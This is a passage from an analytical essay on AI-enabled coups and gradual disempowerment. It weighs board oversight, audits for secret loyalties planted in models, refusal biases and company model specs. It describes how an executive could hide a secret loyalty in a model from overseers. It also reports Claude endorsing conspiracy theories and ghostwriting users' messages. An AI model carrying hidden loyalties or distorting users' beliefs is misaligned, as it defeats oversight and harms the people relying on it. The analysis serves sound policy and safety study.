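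| Who | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with five seats for trustees | One share that elects a majority of the board | No vote on most other matters |
| The seven co-founders | One share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else | Lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days |
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of the vote | Generally can't change the outcome of a vote |

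The trust is the most promising check. A board can normally dismiss a chief executive, and here the trustees choose most of the directors. Neither the trustees' share nor the founders' brings any profits. At the time of the filing, the trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. One of the five seats was then empty. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described another useful power of the trustees, advance notice of certain major decisions by the board.

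The founders' share protects the company from a hostile investor, since issuing more stock can't dilute its voting power. It also protects the founders from other shareholders, and they keep this control even if they give away nearly all their own stock. The share offers some protection against a single ambitious founder, who would need the support of at least three others, because its votes follow those of the public shareholders if most of the founders can't agree on how to use it. It doesn't protect against a plot that most of the founders support, although the directors chosen by the trust could still resist one.

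The durability of the trust's position is less certain. Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the filing, that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the arrangement, though the new share structure may have changed how that would work. The trust can be no harder to remove than the company's own rules make it, and a government that took over the company could ignore the trust.

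A bigger problem is that trustees and directors don't watch models being trained. An executive who planted a secret loyalty in a model would hide it from them, and they would normally get their information from managers who report to that executive. Besides the power to dismiss executives, a board needs people who can inspect the training process and report to it directly. Ownership structure alone doesn't show whether directors would hear of an attempt, but Forethought's proposed rehearsal of such a plot would.

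Anthropic's arrangement is also unusual. Lichtenberg notes that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, which usually gives founders most of the votes. It would be even harder to say who could dismiss the chief executive at a company with that kind of founder control and no independent body choosing the board.

### Safeguards that move the risk to someone else

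Even a safeguard that works might not make a coup less likely overall. According to the summary of her 80,000 Hours interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar thinks measures aimed at particular power grabs, such as audits for secret loyalties, are helpful but narrow. They could backfire by making one actor less likely to seize power and another more likely.

Good audits might convince an army that no company executive has tampered with its robots, and the army might then deploy many more of them, sooner. If nobody has settled what the robots should do when the president gives an unlawful order, the audits will have helped to build a force that is reliably loyal to the president. The contract dispute suggests another risk, that a company that tries to restrain the government could lose its influence to one that doesn't.

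Refusals may also favour some actors over others. Martorell and colleagues compared requests in which a user wanted another party to lose power but stood to gain none. They found that the odds of a refusal were about 17% lower when the user was on China's side and the target on America's than when the sides were reversed. Models from both countries showed the same pattern. The effect was small, at most 1.7 percentage points in the raw refusal rates. Many models also refused much more often in some languages than in others, which a user could exploit by translating a request.

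Hadshar tentatively prefers measures that would help no matter who was trying to take power. She wants the public to have AI tools for checking facts and making forecasts, and legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have access to the best models. She would also like more openness about what companies' systems can do and what deals they make with governments, and more widely distributed computing power. These measures would help against both coups and slower routes to concentrated power. But their effects are even harder to measure than an audit's, and nobody can say how much better informed a legislature must be to stop a president from seizing power.

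For her objection to rule out any net benefit from a narrow safeguard, the safeguard would have to raise the risk from other people by at least as much as it lowered the risk from its target. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an executive and a head of state each have a 4% chance of staging a successful coup. Audits reduce the executive's chance to 1%, but they also make the army trust AI more, which raises the head of state's chance to 5%. The total still falls from about 8% to about 6%. If the head of state's chance rose to 8% instead, the audits would have done harm. Which outcome is more realistic depends on how much audits affect the army's decisions, and there is no evidence on that yet.

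The other reply is to use several partial barriers at once, which Forethought recommends, as do Banerjee and Aarne. If a plotter must get past three independent barriers that each stop half of all attempts, only one attempt in eight succeeds. Even a plotter who could beat every barrier would need more time and helpers, and would be more likely to be exposed. Guarding against both executives and heads of state also makes the risk less likely to shift from one group to the other.

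The calculation depends on the barriers being independent, and barriers of the same kind often aren't. Running an audit three times won't help much if it misses the same hidden loyalty each time. Three different safeguards won't help much either if one person controls them all. A chief executive who appoints the auditors, keeps the logs and negotiates the military contract could weaken all three without asking anyone. If the auditors answered to an independent board and a legislature had fixed the terms of the contract, the executive would have to deceive or win over people in several institutions, any of whom might report the plot.

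## Whether the lack of a culprit explains the difference

One explanation for why AI-enabled coups became easier to act on than gradual disempowerment is that only coups have a culprit. One way to test this is to imagine the same change happening twice, once with a culprit and once without.

### One ministry, automated twice

Suppose a country's pensions and benefits ministry replaces 9,000 of its 10,000 staff with AI agents. In the first version, the minister wants personal control over the payments, has the agents put ministerial orders above the law, and plans to delay money to districts that vote for the opposition. The old staff might have objected or told a newspaper. In the second version, the minister only wants to save money. The agents follow the law, pay people faster than before and make fewer mistakes.

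In both versions, the country loses 9,000 people who could have refused an improper order. The possible safeguards are very different:

| | The minister wants control | The minister wants to save money |
|---|---|---|
| What could a model refuse? | Orders to put the minister above the law, delay opponents' payments or hide the records | Almost nothing, since each request is ordinary office work |
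| What could an auditor find? | Instructions that favour the minister, or slower payments in opposition districts | No fault in the model, but perhaps a ministry that can't run without it |
| Whom could a law bind? | The minister, and any supplier who helped | Every minister, if the law says how much human capacity to keep |

Even in the first version, a model might help with part of the plan if the minister asked which jobs to cut first without explaining why. In the second version, a developer could train its model never to replace officials, but the ministry would buy another model. Such a broad rule would also block a lot of harmless automation.

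An auditor looking for the controlling minister's influence could give the agents the same order twice, once from the minister and once from a junior official, and compare what they do. An auditor who found nothing wrong with the thrifty minister's agents would be right. Someone would have to examine the ministry instead of the agents, and ask how many decisions a person could still reverse and how long rebuilding the staff would take. A government could order such a review now, but nobody has settled which answers should count as a failure.

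The two versions differ least when it comes to the law. A parliament could require every ministry to keep enough trained people to run essential services for a month without AI, and to practise doing so each year. A minister who didn't comply would be breaking the rule whatever their motives. The rule would cost money, though, and it wouldn't restore the government's need for its citizens' work and taxes. The lack of a culprit therefore explains fairly well why gradual disempowerment has no equivalent of a refusal rule or an alignment audit, but it is a poor explanation for the lack of laws.

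The second version can also turn into the first. If someone who wants control replaces the thrifty minister, they will inherit a ministry with hardly anyone left to object. A staffing rule would then guard against a power grab, even though parliament adopted it without suspecting anyone.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call only the second version structural, because replacing the thrifty minister with another under the same budget pressure would change very little. The usual remedies for misuse and accidents, changing a malicious person's motives or making an engineer more careful, wouldn't help here. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to the European railway system before the First World War. On one disputed interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn largely defensive decisions into a huge war even though the trains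 ran as intended and nobody misused them.

If officials had warned the thrifty minister that nobody would be able to take the work back from AI, and the minister had gone ahead anyway, many people would call that negligence. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online debate about these categories, one participant said that negligent disasters fall between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, added that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Calling a disaster structural may therefore discourage people from looking for somebody to hold responsible, even when somebody ignored a clear warning.

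### How a problem acquires a culprit

Whether a problem has a culprit depends partly on how people describe it. In 1989, the political scientist Deborah Stone set out a theory of these descriptions, which she called causal stories. As *Measles, Media and Memory* summarises it, they can present the cause of a political problem as accidental, inadvertent, mechanical or intentional. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* gives natural disasters as examples of accidental causes, and companies that chose profit over pollution control as an example of an intentional one. Mechanical causes are things without a will of their own that people have designed or trained.

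In these terms, the controlling minister is an intentional cause who works through a mechanical one, the AI agents. The thrifty minister is an inadvertent cause. But these descriptions can change. *Measles, Media and Memory* traces two American newspapers' coverage of measles after a vaccine became available. At first they presented the disease as an accident of nature that people could now avoid. Later they wrote about parents who didn't understand the value of vaccination, and politicians who didn't realise that budget cuts would spread disease. Finally, they blamed people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation.

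An opposition politician could accuse the supplier of knowingly selling a system that the ministry could never give up. The accusation might be true, and it would be easier to campaign on than a general loss of human influence. But it could lead to the wrong remedy, since punishing one supplier would leave its competitors free to sell the same thing.

Research on blame suggests why a culprit might attract attention. According to *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, people commonly react with anger when they hold individuals responsible, and are more likely to feel sympathy when they see the cause as structural. They also tend to overestimate the role of character and underestimate that of circumstances. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy*, a paper on lifestyle-related illness, gives the example of a fire that people say was caused by lightning,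 rarely mentioning the oxygen it also needed.

A coup plotter is like the lightning, and a state that can run without its people is like the oxygen. The same paper argues that once people hold one party responsible, they tend to hold others less responsible, even when several are fully responsible. If this also applies to AI, a warning about an ambitious chief executive could make people less interested in the conditions that would let the executive succeed.

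This research concerns blame for harm more than planning against future harm, and an AI-enabled coup hasn't happened. People who expect one don't agree on the likely culprit, which makes it hard to be angry with anyone in particular. When Hadshar announced her 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration in *New 80k problem profile*, she noted that some people worried about deliberate power-seeking mostly fear the head of an AI company, while others mostly fear a head of state.

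Blame also doesn't determine what governments do. As newspapers increasingly blamed individuals for measles, the US federal government took on a larger role in overseeing and providing vaccination, and states gave local authorities more power to require it.

A Norwegian case is more direct evidence against the culprit explanation. *Raising complex public health challenges on local government agendas* examined how one community responded to young people who were not in education, employment or training. Describing this as a demographic and workforce problem, instead of a failing of the young people, appeared crucial for getting local businesses involved. It also helped make the issue a political priority. This is a single community, and local employers presumably had their own reasons to want more workers. But the lesson may be that people act on a problem when it affects something they already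 care about. A finance ministry, for example, might pay more attention to a warning about income tax than to one about human agency, even though neither warning names a culprit.

### Rules for problems with many contributors

Pollution and financial instability are a larger test, because both led to rules although no single actor was responsible for the whole problem. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a case in which countries contained a technology's unintended effects. Most people who made or used refrigerators and spray cans meant no harm. Governments didn't need to show that anyone did, because they could list the chemicals and limit how much each country produced and consumed.

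Bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis worked similarly. Regulators made banks fund more of their business with shareholders' money, so that losses were less likely to make them fail. The requirement applied to careful banks as well as reckless ones.

Both examples have some culprits. The textbook's example of an intentional cause is a polluting company, and many people blamed bankers for the 2008 financial crisis. Anger may have helped get the rules passed. But a rule can work if someone obeys it, even if that person has done nothing wrong. Many people and companies could follow rules to limit gradual disempowerment. For example, a minister could keep trained staff, and a company could pay a tax on AI.

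Gradual disempowerment lacks a quantity to regulate, such as tonnes of a chemical or a bank's capital. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say collective rules require a sufficiently common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring them, and the political means to punish anyone who crosses them. Researchers are still working on the first three for gradual disempowerment. These requirements aren't fully met for coups either, since nobody knows how many military robots are too many for one person to command. But people can agree that the president shouldn't have a private army without first agreeing on that number.

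The timing of warnings also matters. The banking rules followed an obvious crisis, and scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer two years before the Montreal Protocol. Gradual disempowerment might never produce such a clear warning. A coup might not produce one in time to act either, but past coups give officials some idea of what to prevent.

Success at home wouldn't guarantee success abroad, because no authority above countries can change all their incentives at once. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can do this, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe think regulators often lack the money and skill. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's other example of cooperation, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, limited American and Soviet missile defences from 1972, but the United States withdrew in 2002. A country that kept humans in its ministries while its rivals automated would face the same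 temptation to leave an agreement.

### Explanations that don't need a culprit

Coups may have been easier to act on for practical reasons that don't depend on there being a culprit. *Global priority for the care of orphans and other vulnerable children* draws on research into why some social problems become political priorities. Problems get more attention when they affect people who have political power and public sympathy, when they seem relatively simple to address, and when institutions and funding already favour action.

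Overlap with existing work is the best-supported of the practical explanations. In the post announcing Forethought's paper, Davidson wrote that several measures would help against both coups and AI systems that seize power for themselves. He listed alignment audits, openness about what AI can do, monitoring for suspicious behaviour, and security that stops insiders from tampering with training. AI safety researchers already had reasons to work on these. For example, Anthropic published its study of audits for hidden objectives in March 2025, a month before the coup paper appeared.

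Forethought could therefore take tools designed for untrustworthy AI and explain how they would help against untrustworthy people, instead of inventing a whole set of safeguards. Researchers working on gradual disempowerment can also borrow tools, for example from civil service law, tax policy and competition law. But governments control most of those tools, and AI safety researchers have less experience with them.

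Preventing coups also requires persuading fewer people at the start. A few managers can change a model spec, and one reader of Davidson's post thought it would be quite easy to interest governments in the subject. Human oversight of a whole civil service would need support from legislators, ministers and budget officials in each country. But relying on a few decision-makers is also risky, and another reader imagined leaders responding to the danger of coups by installing their own allies to supervise AI companies.

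The two problems also differ in how much it costs to act on them. An AI company would lose very few honest customers by refusing to help with coups, whereas a rule that kept officials in the automated ministry would remove part of the saving that the ministry was paying for. *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, a paper on climate policy, argues that the main obstacle to dealing with such problems is that political institutions, voters and consumers give too much weight to their immediate interests, even when delay clearly harms their long-term ones.

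The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense suggests that an identifiable potential wrongdoer isn't enough to make a safeguard easy to adopt. Anthropic's limits concerned particular uses by a particular customer, so it was clear who might break them. The department still rejected them because they restricted things it wanted to be free to do. One dispute can't establish how much such restrictions matter in general, but it suggests that the first safeguards against coups to spread will be those that least restrict the parties who have to accept them.

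There may also be easy first steps against gradual disempowerment. The climate paper argues that small policy changes can have large effects if they start a process that becomes harder to reverse over time. Parliament might begin by giving every claimant at the ministry the right to appeal to a human official. The ministry would then have to keep some experienced staff, and those staff, the claimants and their lawyers would all have a reason to defend the right later. The measure is modest, and competition could still weaken it.

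Some people hold back from working on gradual disempowerment because they doubt the theory. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely the different scenarios are, partly because they are hard to separate from power-seeking AI and from questions about the moral status of digital minds. It is also unsure which interventions are best. Hadshar wishes people better understood the relative importance of power grabs and gradual disempowerment. These uncertainties, along with Davidson's doubts about how likely the danger is, give funders and researchers a defensible reason to work on something else.

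Such doubts explain a lack of effort better than they explain why people who accept the theory, such as Kulveit and colleagues, have no plan. Kulveit has observed others avoiding the subject, but that can't explain why those who accept the theory lack a plan either. They seem to have difficulty because the problem involves many institutions and has no agreed measure of success.

Coups were not an obvious problem for large numbers of people to work on either. 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk of extreme power concentration in mind for now rather than work on it directly, because badly executed plans could backfire.

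Overlap and low cost probably explain more of the difference in timing than the presence of a culprit does. The culprit explains more about the form of the safeguards, since a model can refuse a plotter and an auditor can look for a plotter's instructions. Governments' future choices could test this judgement. Cost matters more if they readily adopt a cheap structural measure, such as publishing how many automated decisions a person has reviewed, but resist expensive controls on their own leaders. The culprit explanation will look much better if they do the reverse.

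### Could work on the obvious problem do harm?

Safeguards against coups could be easier to develop and still be the wrong thing to work on. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai argues that progress on problems leaders already understand has low or even negative expected value for preventing an existential catastrophe. If leaders won't release a system until those problems look solved, solving them brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the problems they don't see.

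Suppose a company will release a powerful system once it can detect secret loyalties, the only remaining danger its leaders recognise. Learning to detect them will take four years. Other researchers need five years to work out how to prevent gradual disempowerment, so the system will arrive one year too early. If extra staff solve the problem of secret loyalties in two years, the system will arrive three years too early.

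Dai concludes that explaining an obscure problem to decision-makers is more important than working directly on either obscure or well-understood problems, and that making it very clear to them is almost as good as solving it. Dai thinks researchers should consider moving on once they have made a problem clear to leaders, because solving it could do harm by removing the last reason for delay while other problems remain obscure.

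The argument depends on leaders waiting. One reader doubted this and expected competition to make them deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. Another gave an example relevant to coups, saying that no company would delay a dangerous system because its model spec was poor. Improving the spec would therefore make the system safer without leading the company to deploy it sooner.

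Dai replied to a similar objection by narrowing the claim to problems that are likely to delay deployment. Under the narrower claim, adding a rule against coups to a model spec is probably harmless. Better audits are a harder case because they could speed up the automation of ministries as well as armies. A cautious minister might wait for an audit before replacing officials with AI, and a clean result would remove the reason to wait, even if nobody ever attempted a coup.

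Others objected that legibility comes in degrees. Work on a partly understood problem can make it more legible, for instance by producing a demonstration that leaders can't easily dismiss. Legibility also tends to rise with tractability, so the best time to work on a problem may be when people have just begun to see it. Dai's comparison holds tractability fixed, but tractability is rarely fixed when people choose between real problems.

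Solving a familiar problem can also help solve an obscure one. Audits for secret loyalties are an example, since Greenblatt's personal AI representatives would need them too. Dai anticipated this objection and attributed a version of it to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Dai would still ask whether an auditor's time was better spent on some less familiar problem.

Gradual disempowerment may become easier to understand. One reader noted that some groups already grasp it more easily than others. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz found the argument obvious, while others thought that solving alignment would also solve this problem. Different people would therefore need different explanations. An official who worries about coups already understands that rulers depend on human staff, and could apply the same idea to a ministry that automates to save money.

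Davidson has suggested that concern about coups might even slow AI development. If the world won't slow down because of the risk of AI takeover, he wrote, a warning about people seizing power might be more convincing and achieve many of the same goals. One of his readers feared that leaders who believed the warning would instead race harder against China. There is no good evidence yet on which response is more likely.

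A slowdown won on these grounds might also not last. Dai made a similar criticism of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI and focuses on the danger of misaligned systems taking over. If somebody finds a way to align AI, the public may see no further reason to hold back. A government that paused only because of secret loyalties might likewise resume once auditors could detect them, with no plan for what its citizens would do when the government no longer needed their work.

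## Whether coup concern displaced structural concern in AI companies

Dai's argument concerns the order in which people solve problems. A simpler worry is that the people now working on coups would otherwise have worked on structural risks. AI companies are a likely place for this to happen, because they have a limited number of safety researchers and many safeguards against coups need those researchers' time. Nobody appears to have measured whether it happened.

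### What would count as evidence

The clearest evidence of displacement would be a company that cut or refused a project on structural risks after Forethought published its paper on AI-enabled coups in April 2025, and gave coup work as the reason. If the company gave no reason, its records might still show that it had moved the project's staff to coup safeguards.

A rise in the share of a company's staff working on coups doesn't show that coup concern displaced structural concern. Suppose a company had four people working on structural risks in March 2025, studying AI's effects on the economy and politics, and nobody working on coups. A year later it has five people on structural risks and ten on coups. The structural share has fallen from 100% to a third, but the structural team has grown. Coup concern displaced structural work only if the company would otherwise have had more than five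 people on it.

A shrinking structural research team would be more suspicious, but someone would still have to establish why it shrank. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, examines a similar, older accusation, that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts from the harm AI does today. For the accusation to hold, the talk must have caused some change, such as more hype and investment, and that change must have drawn attention away from present harms. The analysis offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction. Similarly, faster progress in AI might make executives more afraid of coups and also lead them to move structural researchers onto products, without either change causing the other.

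Competition could also reduce structural work. OpenAI revised its safety framework in the same month that the coup paper appeared, and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, blamed "competitive pressure" (Fortune, 2025). That is one critic's opinion, but a company under such pressure might cut structural work even if no one there had heard of Forethought.

It is also hard to say which work counts as coup prevention. A company that hires someone to look for hidden objectives in its models may be worried about an ambitious executive, a foreign spy or the model itself, and its budget would look the same in each case.

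Companies rarely publish anything that would settle whether concern about coups displaced concern about structural harms. They publish rules for their models, research papers and funding announcements, but these would seldom mention a project that a manager turned down. Although a few such documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are not a complete survey of company rules, they can show whether those companies kept writing about structural harms after April 2025, and what reasons they gave when they left such harms out.

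### Experiments on what people worry about

Researchers have tested whether one AI worry displaces another among the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

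Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how much they would matter. Headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it.

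The only sign of displacement came in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was close to zero and in the opposite direction.

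This is fairly good evidence that people can take on a new worry about AI without giving up an old one. It is weaker evidence about companies, because someone can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a manager with ten researchers can't assign all ten to every project. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, also treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and institutional agendas. A committee could drop a project on structural risks even if none of its members had become less concerned about them.

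The experiments also compared future risks with immediate ones, a division that doesn't separate coups from gradual disempowerment. Both are mostly future dangers, and job losses, which participants considered among AI's most pressing immediate risks, are part of the gradual account. An experiment closer to the situation in companies would give research managers a fixed budget and a list of projects, ask half of them to read Forethought's paper first, and compare how much each half spent on structural work.

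### OpenAI's rules cover some of both dangers

Forethought considers model specs one of the most tractable safeguards against coups, so they are an early place to look for signs that concern about coups changed what companies do. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) begins with "red-line principles" that apply wherever the company deploys its models. One principle forbids anyone to use the models for severe harms, including crimes against humanity, persecution and mass surveillance. Another, based on the idea that humanity should control how people use AI and how developers shape its behaviour, rules out using the models for large-scale manipulation or exclusion, "undermining human autonomy", or eroding participation in civic processes.

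OpenAI's red lines don't mention coups by name, although a plotter would probably need some of what they forbid. They also cover autonomy and civic participation, which are closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose. But the principle forbids people to use a model to undermine these things, which suggests somebody who intends the harm. A party that used AI to keep its opponents from voting would cross the line, but the minister who automated the benefits ministry to save money probably wouldn't, because the minister is using AI to pay pensions. The rule therefore names a structural harm but seems to prohibit mainly causing it deliberately.

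A more detailed rule, "No other objectives", prohibits secret loyalties, such as a model secretly serving an executive. A model may pursue only goals that follow from its legitimate instructions and from the version of the spec that OpenAI used to train it. It must not seek revenue for OpenAI, or accumulate money or computing power for itself.

The same rule bars models from enforcing the law on their own initiative, for example by whistleblowing. A model that came across a plot could refuse to help but couldn't report it unprompted. OpenAI relies instead on automated monitoring and human reviewers, who may refer cases to law enforcement if they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm. If the plotters ran the company, they might also control the reviewers.

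OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe how the company changed the spec after the coup paper came out:

| Update | Main changes | Relevance to the two dangers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | A top level of rules that nothing in a conversation can override, the "No other objectives" rule, and limits on how far AI agents may act alone | Could help against secret loyalties and against AI systems seeking power |
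| 27 October 2025 | A rule that supports users' ties to other people, and more guidance on mental health | Concerns individuals' dependence on AI |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users under 18 | Little |
| 18 August 2026 | Clearer rules on how models relate to teenagers, on false premises, and on what models can and can't do | Concerns individuals' dependence on AI, in part |

Before September 2025, the highest rules in OpenAI's Model Spec had the same authority as system messages, which are standing instructions that only OpenAI can give under the spec. The update ranked those rules above system messages. This restrains an employee who can write a system message, but not one who can rewrite the spec or retrain the model.

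None of the four summaries mentions coups. The September summary mentions "expanded context" on safe behaviour and usage in the spec's overview, where the red lines appear in the October version. It doesn't name the red lines, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI added them then or earlier. OpenAI therefore either wrote a principle about civic participation five months after Forethought's paper or kept an existing one after the paper was published. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, OpenAI still cited the red lines as commitments and said it didn't want control of AI to be "concentrated in the hands of a few". Neither possibility suggests that concern about coups displaced this structural principle, though a line-by-line comparison of every version since 2024 might find that OpenAI dropped something less prominent.

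The March post also gives a more ordinary reason why a model spec might neglect gradual disempowerment. OpenAI usually writes the spec to describe how its models should behave now or up to about three months ahead. Most changes come from public feedback, problems staff notice in testing, new policies and new products. A loss of human influence spread over 20 years wouldn't prompt many complaints about a particular ChatGPT reply. OpenAI also leaves the question of how society adjusts to AI to separate work it calls "AI resilience", so changes in the spec can't show whether that work has grown or shrunk.

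Models may not follow a rule in the spec, as the experiments on refusals suggest, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully do so. But crowding out depends on how a company uses its staff's time, and writing a sentence about coups takes very little of it. Training models to follow the sentence and testing whether they do would take more, so a shortage of researchers could matter there.

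### Google DeepMind had already left structural risks out

In early April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues) set out Google DeepMind's plan to prevent AI from severely harming humanity. It describes four kinds of risk. Misuse is when a user deliberately causes harm with AI, misalignment is when an AI system knowingly causes harm its developer didn't intend, and a mistake is when the system causes harm without knowing it. The paper defines structural risks much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe did in 2019, as harms that changing one person or one AI system wouldn't have prevented.

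The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe accidents much less likely. They also leave out structural risks because these are "much harder for an AI developer to address". Each structural risk may need its own solution, often involving new norms or institutions.

Concern about coups can't explain this decision. The paper quotes a forecast as it stood "at the time of writing in late October 2024", so at least part of it was written before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared and about six months before Forethought published anything on coups. Dafoe co-wrote the paper, so unfamiliarity with structural risk doesn't explain the decision either.

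The paper's assumptions about AI timelines provide another explanation. Shah and colleagues think AI matching the top 1% of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks could plausibly exist by 2030. They therefore prefer safeguards that a developer could quickly add to its existing training methods, and a refusal rule meets that requirement much better than a new public institution.

Coups by insiders don't fit well into DeepMind's April 2025 technical safety plan either. The plan defines misuse as something a user does against the developer's intent, but if a chief executive orders a secret loyalty, it is unclear whose intent counts as the developer's. For the same reason, a secretly loyal model might not count as misaligned. Some of the proposed measures would still help, such as limiting how many people can access a model's weights without anyone else's approval. But the plan mostly guards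 against outsiders and AI systems themselves. It gives little direct attention to either coups or structural risks, so it did not favour coups over structural risks.

DeepMind's plan would also be a poor baseline for measuring change. If its technical safety staff did no work on structural risks in 2026, that would be consistent with the plan, and its policy and governance staff might have been working on those risks throughout. Shah and colleagues say that structural risks need better governance, which technical work can support, since a regulator can only require behavior that developers know how to train into models.

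### Anthropic paid for work on the economy

Anthropic is a good company in which to check whether concern about coups displaced structural concern, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned prominently about powerful people misusing AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted a January essay in which Amodei wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." He named AI companies as the next source of risk after authoritarian governments, noting that they control data centres and the most advanced models, and that some could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

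Six months later Anthropic announced $200 million for outside research on how to prepare society for AI's economic effects. *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) lists five priorities: how companies introduce AI at work, how to help people change jobs, income support, giving workers a stake in AI's profits, and public investment. The fund grew out of a programme that began in mid-2025, so Anthropic both started and expanded this work after the coup paper.

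Some projects Anthropic invites are close to proposals for limiting gradual disempowerment. Researchers could test accounts that give everyone some capital before AI displaces them, or compare a tax on AI use with one on corporate profits. Others could pay people an unconditional, liveable income for years and measure the effects, including on civic participation. That would produce evidence on whether people who don't need to work stay politically active, but not on whether a government that no longer needed their taxes would listen to them.

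The fund is therefore evidence that structural work grew, but mostly on its economic side. Nothing in the five priorities directly concerns how people would keep influence over the state, and an income that depends on the state could weaken that influence. The research agenda doesn't mention coups or say how much Anthropic spends on safeguards against them, so the fund can't be compared with that spending. Anthropic also has its own reasons to study jobs, since voters and politicians are likely to blame AI companies if many people lose theirs.

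Many of the small research projects that Raymond Douglas proposed would be ineligible for Anthropic's grants. Anthropic plans to make most grants between $5 million and $30 million, which would mean roughly 7 to 40 of them. It won't directly fund anything below $1 million or accept applications from people acting in a personal capacity. The reason it gives is that its earlier programme had trouble managing many small grants at once, so rejecting these projects wouldn't necessarily mean that it had lost interest in gradual disempowerment.

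### Measuring disempowerment one conversation at a time

Anthropic staff have also worked on disempowerment directly. Two of them co-wrote *Who's in Charge?* with Douglas and Duvenaud. The January 2026 study used Clio, an automated tool designed to protect users' privacy, to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude.

The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince the person that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them into caring less about nature than they really do. Or the person might ask AI to write a public comment and submit it even though it doesn't express their own view.

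Severe cases were rare. The most common type, the potential for severely distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About one in 300 showed signs of a severely vulnerable user. Rates were considerably higher in conversations about relationships and other personal subjects. In some of these, Claude wrote every message a user sent to a romantic interest, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and told the user when to send each one.

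These figures measure the potential for harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what users did next. In a few conversations, they found people who had acted on a conspiracy theory Claude had endorsed, or who regretted sending messages Claude had written. In a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, moderate and severe cases increased over time, especially after May 2025. The cause is uncertain, since the kinds of people who leave feedback may have changed.

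Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company that trains its models to please users could therefore make the problem worse, and one that fixed it might see its ratings fall. This suggests why a company might neglect the problem even if coups had never come up. In his best argument against his own view, Davidson described a future in which this happens on a larger scale and flattering AI wins customers.

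*Who's in Charge?* doesn't measure gradual disempowerment. Under its definition, someone who loses both their job and their political influence to AI isn't disempowered if they understand what has happened and keep acting on their own values. The researchers chose something they could study, and privacy rules limited them to one conversation at a time. Their choice suggests that difficulty of measurement can shift structural research from institutions to individuals, even without competition from concern about coups.

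### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for limits on AI development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each increase. Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and that companies must preserve people's individual agency and humanity's control over its future.

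These aims cover much of what people could lose in both accounts. The proposed limit fits the accounts less well. It could help against a small group with exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. But a president with an army of obedient robots would only need them to be about as good as human soldiers, and a ministry can replace its staff with AI that is no better at the work if the AI costs less.

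Altman and Brockman also wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power." Forethought would partly agree, since it wants several independent AI projects, but Kulveit and colleagues see competition as one of the main reasons companies and governments would replace people. An agreement that kept the strongest models roughly equal could make a coup harder and still leave every company with the same reason to automate.

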